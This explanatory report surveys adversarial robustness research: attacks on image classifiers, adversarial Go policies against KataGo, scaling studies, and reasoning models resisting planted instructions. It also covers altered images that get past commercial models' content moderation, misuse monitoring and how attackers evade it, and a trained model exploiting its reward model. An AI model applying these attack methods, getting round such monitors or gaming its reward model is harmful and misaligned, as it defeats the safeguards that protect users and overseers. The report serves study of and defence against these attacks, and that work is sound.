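The limit comes from the problem itself, so it holds even with infinite data. Shortcuts create the same conflict. In the cows and camels example, ignoring the background lowered the score on the ordinary test by five points. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) applies the argument to distribution shift and proposes training models to rely on causes of the label, which should stay predictive when the surroundings change.

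In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues object that real image classes do not overlap like this. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes differ by about 54/255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 could close at most 16/255 of that gap, even by altering both images. A classifier that labelled each image by the nearest class would therefore be accurate and robust on this data. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy that robust networks lose in practice to training methods.

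Their argument proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 photographs. They also measured distances only between photographs in the dataset. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found show that the boundary people draw between classes can be closer to a photograph than any photograph of another class is. These images were a minority of the failures, so an unavoidable conflict may exist on CIFAR-10, but it explains only some of the failures.

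### Why Go need not have this conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy π* guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent σ:

v(π*, σ) ≥ v*

In Go, a perfect player with a winning position is guaranteed to beat any opponent, whether an ordinary player or a trained adversary, so it gives up no wins by avoiding traps. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors does give up winnings against weak opponents, but the possible results in Go are simpler because nothing is random or hidden. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly for this reason, and Wang and colleagues note that average strength should predict worst-case strength in such an adversarial setting.

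The rules of Go do not force a conflict between robustness and strength in ordinary play, yet KataGo still fails, so this conflict cannot be a general explanation. The repaired KataGo did become slightly weaker in ordinary play, but that must come from a limited network or limited training.

### Inputs that training does not reach

Training corrects mistakes only on the inputs it includes, so performance on other inputs depends on how well the system generalises. This is easy to check in small games such as noughts and crosses, where *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared an AlphaZero agent's estimates with the true value of every legal position. The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited during training.

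Self-play can also narrow the range of positions an agent trains on. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) tested an agent on a game with 4,257 positions. The agent reached at most about 35% of them in a round of self-play, and that share fell once it had settled on a strategy. AlphaZero also starts every training game from the opening position, so many games end before they reach deep positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) instead started training games from positions at all stages of play. The agent visited a wider range of positions and judged positions more accurately.

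Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play also caused the loop weakness in Go, which remained in a program that used a transformer. But nearly every position in a long game of Go is new, and KataGo handles most of them very well. Gaps in training coverage alone therefore don't explain why it generalises to those positions and not to loops. Even the programs that had trained on many loops lost to new variations. Missing experience probably created the weakness, but it persisted because the programs generalised poorly.

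Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer related evidence for images. They collected images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence, and measured how many independent directions the images vary in:

dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. For CIFAR-10 images, the result ranges from 1, if they vary in only one direction, to 3,072, if they vary equally in all directions. Real photographs of a class scored about 10, while the images that an ordinary network accepted scored about 3,060. Most of the accepted images looked like noise to people. A region that fills so much of the space comes close to almost any photograph, so a small change to a photograph may be enough to move it into the region.

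Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's regions had about 250. CLIP's regions had more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, whether the text described a bedroom or was gibberish, so training on hundreds of millions of captioned images had not removed the problem. The link between robustness and dimension is a correlation, though, and some of the measured spread may come from the random noise that the researchers altered to make each sample.

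### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Image attacks | Natural shift | Shortcuts | Malware | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden predictive features | Strong: the relabelling experiment | Good: some patterns hold in only one dataset | Strong: networks can recognise the hospital from most parts of an X-ray | Plausible: attackers can dilute predictive byte patterns | Weak: a faulty rule for loops is a similar idea |
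| Too little data or too few parameters | Proved in simple problems | Partial: variety helps more than quantity | Weak: more data from the same source keeps the cue | Partial: newer files help with drift but not attacks | Weak: self-play can supply endless games |
| Conflict with accuracy | Proved in a simple problem, disputed for photographs | Partial: dropping unstable cues can cost accuracy | Strong: the cue raises ordinary test scores | Good: detectors limited to hard-to-remove features caught less malware | None required in Go |
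| Inputs that training does not reach | Partial: attacked images are close to familiar ones | Strong: new cameras and viewpoints | Strong: few examples separate the cue from the label | Strong for new malware families | Strong: rarely visited positions |

The explanations lead to different predictions about larger models. If hidden features are the main cause, size alone will not help, because a larger network can learn more of them. If data is the limit, a larger network will also need more examples. Under the parameter theorem, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. If accuracy and robustness truly conflict, models become more fragile as their ordinary accuracy approaches 100%. If training covers too few situations, a larger model improves only if it generalises better or its training covers more of them, and stronger self-play may cover fewer.

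The evidence favours several causes. Nakkiran's attacks use no shared feature, and in Go, robustness has no built-in conflict with accuracy. Recent theory adds a cause that does not involve training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that networks with random weights have adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similarly broad claim. Because a random network has learned no features and has no accuracy to trade away, its weakness must come from its design and its large number of input dimensions.

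For image attacks alone, one mechanism might still connect many of the findings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Activating one feature slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. This could explain why the alterations look like noise even though a new network can learn something useful from them, as in the relabelling experiment.

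In small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons, more overlap between features made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly. Nobody yet has a way to reduce overlap directly in a network of that size and see whether it becomes more robust.

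## How robustness changes with model size, data and computation

Larger models trained on more data usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs. Whether they also make fewer mistakes under attack depends partly on how testers set up the attack. Testers can run the same attack on every model, design a new one for each, or give the attacker more computation as the models grow. A model can look robust in one of these tests and fragile in another.

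Suppose that a 100-step attack misleads a small model on 80% of inputs and a model ten times larger on 40%. The larger model looks much more robust to this attack, but if 300 steps bring the success rate up to 80%, its size has only made the attack take longer. Each step runs the model, so a step against the larger model takes about ten times as much computation, and the whole attack takes about 30 times as much. That is a real obstacle if the attacker's budget stays the same, but a smaller one if it grows along with the developer's. A new attack might remove the advantage altogether by exploiting an ability that the small model lacks, as when written words in an image mislead CLIP because it can read them.

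### Size and data in 36 image classifiers

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers against a fixed set of attacks. The models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some attacks changed the colours at random, laid half-transparent patterns over the picture or moved the object onto an artificial background. Others used damaged photographs from ImageNet-C or artistic versions of familiar objects, such as paintings and embroidery.

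The researchers averaged each model's attack success rate over six categories of attack and fitted a line:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in parameters was therefore associated with a success rate about 13 percentage points lower. DINOv2-G has 1.14 billion parameters, the logarithm of which is 9.057, so the formula predicts a success rate of 19.9%. The measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest in the study.

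Other models also lie well off the line. The formula predicts 25.6% for four versions of CLIP with 428 million parameters each, but they scored from 18.5% to 27.1% depending on their training data. For PaliGemma, the largest model, it predicts 14.4%, but the model's results in four of the six categories alone put its average above 24%. PaliGemma was not built to classify ImageNet, and the researchers trained only a simple output layer for it. The line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't stay linear far beyond the sizes tested.

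A separate formula for data shows a drop of about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Larger models tend to train on more images, and the correlation between the two was 0.59, so each formula credits one factor with part of the other's effect. Fitting both together gives:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(images)

By this estimate, ten times more data lowers the rate by only half a percentage point if the model stays the same size. But the number of images is a poor measure of how much a model learns from them. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did slightly better than a SigLIP2 model of almost the same size trained on 22 billion.

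The four DINOv2 models are a cleaner test of size, because they all used the same collection of images:

| Attack success rate (%) | 23 million parameters | 87 million | 306 million | 1,140 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour and brightness changes | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Objects on artificial backgrounds | 21.6 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Circle patterns, average of four strengths | 60.2 | 41.9 | 21.2 | 13.4 |
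| Most damaging polygon pattern | 90.1 | 60.2 | 31.1 | 18.3 |

Size helped most against the patterns, while the gains on artificial backgrounds stopped at 306 million parameters.

Training on a particular kind of image damage can improve robustness to it more than increasing model size does. On ten easily distinguished classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26% of pictures correctly under the most damaging polygon pattern. After training on a milder pattern, the same network scored 87%, about the same as the DINOv2 model with 87 million parameters. Six people averaged 93%, though each saw only 25 pictures at that strength. The retrained network handled new shapes well but made more errors when the patterns appeared in new colours.

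None of these attacks used gradients or adapted to the model, so the study did not measure worst-case robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues did use gradient attacks, on CIFAR-10. Larger networks and more data also improved robustness there, but their fitted curve levelled off at about 90% accuracy under attack.

### Language models as classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that search for each model's own weaknesses in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, including recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more harmless of two replies and deciding which of two words was longer.

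The main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and adds them to the end of a text without changing its correct label. In a classification task, it is clear whether an attack has succeeded. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary messages correctly in the spam task, so lack of skill explains little of its failure under attack.

Size alone did not reliably make these models more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare word lengths, size made no apparent difference to Pythia's robustness. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on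 spam.

The attacker's success rate rose steadily with more computation, against models of every size. Reaching a given success rate usually took more steps against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against all the Qwen2.5 models. The total computation always rose with model size, because each step took more computation on a larger model. Howe and colleagues therefore also measured the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used to train the model originally. By this measure, larger models were still harder to attack in most combinations of model family, task and attack.

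### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the attack. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

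Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round used more. Models that were more robust at the start kept their lead without increasing it. Adversarial training also took little computation compared with the original training. In one comparison on spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

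Size mattered more when the attack changed slightly, because larger models had learned a more general defence. The researchers trained Pythia models against attacks that added tokens to the end of a message, then tested them with the tokens inserted nine-tenths of the way through. The larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size.

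To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation A an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on spam after the defender has spent computation D on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie close to a straight line, which is equivalent to:

A = k × Dˢ

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size tested. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled D would only force the attacker to double A. The advantage therefore shifts toward an attacker who can match each increase in the defender's computation. The exponent was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

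As models grew, attackers needed more computation relative to defenders. Howe and colleagues calculate that if this trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending, but none of their models reached that point. They also tested only one defence, and they say that faster ways of generating the attacks used in training could change the balance.

### More thinking before an answer

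Computation can also increase after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more without changing its weights. Similarly, giving the Go program KataGo more search reduced its losses to the cyclic attack but did not end them.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked block of text. An attacker controlled that block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks.

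The success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the models' thinking time increased. Stronger attacks took more thinking time to defeat. This held for fixed attacks and for an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure. In a few cases, the success rate first rose with thinking time, apparently because a model with very little thinking time couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. When the researchers planted instructions on a web page that the model had to read, longer thinking also reduced the success rate of most attacks to near zero.

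One attack used gradients to set the numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of entering text. An outside user could not do this. Longer thinking also helped against this attack, but the attack still worked when the attacker could set enough of these numbers.

More thinking helped on average, but at the same requested level of thinking, the models were often more vulnerable in the 5% of cases where they thought longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the models had become stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker can also try to make a model think less. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, although developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. Human testers needed an average of 23 attempts to get past chat models' safeguards at the highest thinking level and 11 at the lowest, but more thinking helped little where the rules were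 ambiguous.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as their reasoning increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success at keeping a secret phrase out of its answers rose from about 60% to 80%.

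These figures count only the final answer. If an attacker can also read the reasoning, every extra token is another chance to reveal something. When each token has a chance of at least p of containing forbidden material, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least:

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each reasoning token independently has a 0.0001 probability of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The practical harm depends on the task, because a secret in visible reasoning has already leaked, whereas a model that considers a planted instruction may still reject it. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem if the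 model can use outside tools before it finishes thinking.

### Thinking about an image the model misperceives

Longer thinking helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using pictures that other researchers had altered to mislead Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest thinking time shown.

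McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the altered picture. They tested three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Under attack, the average scores on four tests were 1.0 for the ordinary version, which had no adversarial training, 20.1 for the version with a modest amount, and 61.5 for the version with a great deal.

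The researchers then altered images to make each version of the model produce a chosen sentence, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that sentence. After 300 attack steps, the loss for the most robust version was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it, while the loss for the middle version was 7.0 without it and 7.2 with it. The attack on the ordinary version succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure comes from only two runs, but the difference for the most robust version is large.

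Longer reasoning barely improved the accuracy of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, on the altered Bard images until researchers retrained the part that processes images to resist attacks. After that, longer reasoning helped considerably. In one example, the original model described a weevil as having no snout and misidentified it. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times and identified the insect correctly. Adversarial training and longer reasoning can therefore reinforce each other, whereas longer reasoning alone may only elaborate on a misreading of the image.

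### Altered images and the general models of 2026

Newer general-purpose models often resist older attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested one fixed attack on four small OpenAI models, which had to judge whether a picture matched a text. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Within each generation, the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. The same was true of Qwen2.5-VL, where the attack succeeded 65% of the time on the version with 3 billion parameters and 67% on the version with 7 billion.

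M-Attack, introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), shows how misleading such gains can be. The paper reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on ten newer commercial models and measured an average success rate of 36%, with 29% for GPT-5.4. The lower rates look like substantial progress, though the two studies may have counted successes differently.

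Nie and colleagues then built a new attack, O-Attack, using the same three open CLIP networks as M-Attack. Both methods alter a photograph until these networks represent it much as they represent a different picture. M-Attack compares only the networks' final outputs, while O-Attack also compares several earlier layers, uses written descriptions of both pictures, and favours changes that work consistently across the networks. Neither attack queries the commercial models while designing the image.

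The new attack succeeded 77% of the time on the same ten models. The rate was 77% for GPT-5.4, 82% for Claude 4.6 and 81% for Gemini 3.1. The rate averaged 82% on 14 other widely used models. Most of the apparent progress was therefore specific to M-Attack.

The rates depend strongly on the perturbation budget. These are averages for six of the commercial models:

| Largest change per pixel value | M-Attack success (%) | O-Attack success (%) |
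|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 47.7 |
| 12/255 | 29.7 | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 39.7 | 81.4 |

The main results use a limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit in research on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the descriptions of the altered image and the target picture to be more than 50% similar, so some successes were only partial matches. In a separate test that did not depend on that judgment, six commercial models answered questions about the photographs, and their accuracy fell from 61% on the originals to 16% on the altered versions.

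The attack also weakened content moderation. Across four kinds of unsafe image, GPT-5.5 detected 76% of the originals but 9% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 66% of the originals but 1% of the altered versions.

More reasoning did not reliably protect models from the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning, a difference too small to establish that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable. In one case, the model described the photograph correctly when it answered directly but described the attacker's picture after reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 also showed no consistent benefit from reasoning.

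These tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. For Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, Nie and colleagues cite the documentation of Sonnet and Flash-Lite, which are not those companies' largest models. Another attack produced similar errors in October. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. Because these examples were selected, they do not show how often the attack works.

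## Whether the failures of weak systems foretell those of strong ones

The claim that the failures of weak systems predict those of strong ones can mean four things: that strong systems will have exploitable failures at all, that their failures will be of the same kind, that they will be as frequent, or that they will be as easy to find. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, KataGo's repaired networks still lose to loops, but they hardly ever lose to the adversary that first used one.

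### The case that strong systems will be exploitable

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that did much of the Go research, argue for the first claim. Their premise is that an attacker with moderate resources can exploit every current learned system that does a non-trivial task. They knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

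The record in images, malware and games mostly supports this premise, but it is hard to test. FAR.AI divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break, so a defence that survives never counts as evidence against the premise. Researchers also have less reason to publish attacks that failed. The failed attacks that were published, such as the road-sign attacks that rarely worked on real cars, suggest that the published record makes attacks look easier than they are. This affects estimates of how often systems fail, and how much effort an attack takes, more than the claim that failures exist.

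The next premise is that skill does not remove the problem. The evidence is the attacks on KataGo. FAR.AI chose Go because the team expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to resist an opponent, and their search would find perfect moves given enough time. The result is solid, but it covers only one game and one style of training. FAR.AI called for the same test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in a similar way.

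FAR.AI also argues that generality does not improve robustness, because a language model remained exploitable after much adversarial training. That was weak evidence in 2023, when general models were much less capable. The altered photographs that misled ten commercial models in 2026 give the premise more support.

The last premise is that accuracy and robustness conflict, so the most capable systems of any period may be especially vulnerable. The conclusion does not depend on this premise, which is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and robustness conflict in classifying photographs, and the rules of Go do not make them conflict.

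FAR.AI concludes that AI will probably still be exploitable when it becomes "transformative", or powerful enough to reshape the economy. The essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. That is a low bar. A system would pass even if an opponent could always trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade. The authors gave these subjective probabilities:

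| Robustness is solved | Probability | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new idea, or steady progress alongside general ability |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money for defence, and AI that helps with the research |
| Never | 35% | Attacks improve as fast as defences |

They therefore give an 80% chance that robustness will be unsolved when transformative AI arrives, but a 65% chance that somebody will eventually solve it. Their precedent for a late solution is cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades. The US encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, while AES, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows.

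The team's later experiments made Gleave more pessimistic about the near term. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), he said that if researchers can't fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing similar problems in chatbots. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own 2024 account, also predicts that more complicated settings will be harder, but reports that new attacks on the defended programs took more computation to find.

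Gleave's inference depends on robustness being easier to achieve in Go than in other domains. Tseng and colleagues call Go a favourable domain for robustness because the programs are so strong and the task is narrow and inherently adversarial. But Go is harder in other ways. One misjudged group can lose a whole game, and the program has to keep playing against any opponent. A chatbot company can block a user or have a person check a suspicious request, and it may care only about preventing a few kinds of answer.

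### Whether the failures will be of the same kind, and as frequent

Researchers at FAR.AI would be surprised if the systems of 2040 were vulnerable to attacks from the 2020s, though they think new attacks could well succeed. A particular exploit is therefore a poor guide to future failures, and a training method or component that current and future systems share is a better one.

The clearest example comes from Go. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from 2023, KataGo's creator David Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged the positions with loops that he tried on them. He was more than 70% confident that the main cause was convolutional networks combined with too few examples, as he estimated that large loops matter in fewer than one game in a thousand. He had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The transformer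 program that Tseng's team later trained, also by self-play, had the same weakness, so the failure carried over to a new design.

We shouldn't expect a general model trained on text and images to misjudge loops for the same reason. But such models are still vulnerable to altered pixels, and their ability to read and follow instructions has created new weaknesses. The second claim is therefore partly true. Knowing how a strong system is built and trained helps predict some of its failures, but a list of weaker systems' failures will leave out those that come with new abilities.

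The third claim has the least support. Models usually make fewer errors on ordinary inputs as they improve. GPT-4, for example, made word-overlap mistakes far less often than BERT. Accuracy on photographs from new sources also tends to rise with ordinary accuracy. Under attack, however, the failure rate depends heavily on the attack as well as the model. Newer commercial models resisted M-Attack fairly well, but O-Attack misled them about twice as often.

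### Whether competence would remove them

One objection to FAR.AI's argument is that these failures are simply due to incompetence. Someone who really understood Go would not lose a huge group to a beginner's capture, so perhaps current systems only imitate intelligence and the failures will disappear once systems are really intelligent. FAR.AI grants that incompetence is one of the main causes and finds the objection plausible.

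KataGo poses a problem for this objection. It is incompetent at handling loops of stones but superhuman at nearly everything else in Go, and years of general improvement did not fix the weakness. A transformative system could still have gaps like this. For the objection to hold, general competence must eventually close all of them, and people are the only generally competent minds available for comparison. The essay raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, but that theirs are harder to find.

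Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool classifiers also fool people. They added a layer to each of ten image classifiers to imitate the blur of the human eye, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once, changing each pixel value by up to 32/255. Then 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

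People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on a control version, in which the researchers turned the added pattern upside down before applying it. The control contains the same amount of change but has almost no effect on classifiers. In an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found an increase over the control of 4 to 9 percentage points (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023).

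Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both available labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the label the attack targeted more than half the time, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2/255 to 16/255. In their main experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people compared two versions of the same photograph. In one experiment, they might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and be asked which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people made the choice expected from the alterations 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network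 that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people is real but tiny. When they named what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at a perturbation of 16/255. The pattern slightly influenced their judgement when nothing else in the two pictures could decide the question, whereas in a classifier it overrides the rest of the picture.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found far larger effects by designing the changes with adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The largest changes in the main tests had a Euclidean size of 30, or about 20/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

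| Picture altered using | Effect on people at a size of 30 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary network | Almost none |
| A robust network, towards any wrong animal | About 90% no longer chose the original animal |
| A robust network, towards a chosen animal | About 60% chose that animal (guessing: 11%) |

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Disrupting people as much as a similar robust network still took a change about twice as large.

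These pictures may not have fooled anyone, because if the alteration draws a recognisable bird over a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. The same was true of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people relabelled in the same way as the network. The study had no independent way to establish the true label of an altered picture. The results are strong evidence that a fairly small change can alter what people see, but weaker evidence that people make the same kind of error as classifiers.

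Earlier work on more conspicuous fooling images reached conflicting conclusions. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate a machine's wrong label. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and labels. They attributed much of the agreement to people guessing from features such as colour.

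All these researchers designed their attacks on neural networks and then tried them on people, because nobody can compute the gradients of a brain. Attacks transferred this way are usually weaker than direct ones, so people are at least as susceptible as the measured effects suggest. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people resist their images when given enough time. The brain's many feedback connections, which the tested networks lack, may make people truly robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to images that an attack on those networks would never produce. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, so human vision does not yet prove that competence brings robustness.

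### Frozen models and people who learn

The forum discussion of the Go result centered on a similar question of fairness. The post's author argued that someone who prepared for Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, with a computer, a friend or a book and then beat him would still have won, because the score matters more than where the knowledge came from. One commenter was less sure about unlimited access to a simulation of Carlsen. If someone queried it millions of times to train a program that found a winning trick, the commenter doubted that a person using the trick would count as having beaten Carlsen.

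The number of tries matters a great deal. Suppose that a player has a weakness which any one exploratory game exposes with probability q. The chance of finding it within n games is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 100,000, an opponent who plays 1,000 games has about a 1% chance of finding the weakness, and one who plays a million is almost certain to find it. A program that anyone can run can therefore seem much less robust than a person with the same weakness, because opponents can play far more games against it than against someone who gets tired, charges a fee and has limited time.

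A Go professional who lost a large group to a strange encirclement would watch for it in the next game. A program whose weights are frozen does not learn between games, which is partly why Kellin Pelrine could keep winning with the same idea. An attacker can also return the program to an earlier position and try another move, and can sometimes run its network to learn how it will reply. Every copy of the program has the same flaw, whereas a trick that works on one human champion may fail on another.

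The Go result does not establish that people are more robust than programs, because nobody has searched for a professional player's weaknesses the way they were searched for in KataGo, and it is not clear how anyone could. FAR.AI points out that people are open to extreme manipulation by others, and that some have lost their possessions, freedom or lives to cults.

However, AI systems often face these unfair conditions in actual use. Companies release fixed models, sometimes with their weights, and strangers can test them at length. If a developer releases a stronger model in the same way, attackers have the same chances to search for failures, although each try may take more resources or succeed less often.

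### The cost of attacks, and protection without a flawless model

The fourth claim, that failures will stay as easy to find, is doubtful if it refers to total effort. FAR.AI compares AI with operating systems, which almost certainly still have serious security holes but keep them out of reach of most attackers. In 2023, exploiting a learned system was often "alarmingly easy" by comparison. Attacks on Go programs and language models have since needed more computation as the targets improved. But attackers reuse old attacks and open models, and better AI will help them search, so needing more computation won't necessarily reduce the number of people who can carry out an attack.

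A developer can also make attacks harder by changing the system around the model. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, and suggests basing a defence on this. A company that spots a new attack early and retrains within days might lose little, even if its model is never free of flaws. Such retraining lets an otherwise fixed model learn from a loss, more as a person does.

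Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt, makes a related argument about dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A company's model need not refuse every such request if the company can catch the people who make them. In an example from the surrounding debate, a company can have people review the 0.1% of requests that a monitor flags as most suspicious, and an attacker needs 100 answers. If the monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging each dangerous request, it still has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of the 100.

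That calculation treats the requests as independent, but an attacker who finds wording that evades the monitor once will probably use it again. The method also works only while the company controls access. In the discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the forum version of the post, Greenblatt accepted that the method does not cover openly released models and hoped that nobody would release dangerous ones. Updating also does not help if the first successful attack does irreversible harm.

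The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act sets an "impossibly high bar" by requiring high-risk systems to be resilient to adversarial attack. Research on image classifiers supports that judgement if resilience means that no attack succeeds. The requirement is much less demanding if resilience means that the whole system limits the damage from attacks, as FAR.AI's definition of "solved" would allow.

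### When one model trains or checks another

FAR.AI worries less about outsiders tricking a powerful model than about the models developers use to train and check it. In a common method, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main model to produce answers the reward model rates highly. Training the main model is therefore a search for highly rated answers, whether or not people would agree with the ratings.

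Suppose the reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 and is right except for one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a 10. Its average error is 0.001 points, which looks excellent on a test set. But a main model that tries a million answers during training will produce about 100 of these worthless ones, and each top score makes similar answers more likely. Training therefore has the same effect as an adversary, even if the main model has no intention to cheat. FAR.AI notes that real reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and that developers counter this by penalising the main model for moving too far from its starting point.

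The essay rates several methods by how easily the main model could exploit its helper and how strongly training pushes it to do so. The ratings are the authors' judgements.

| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
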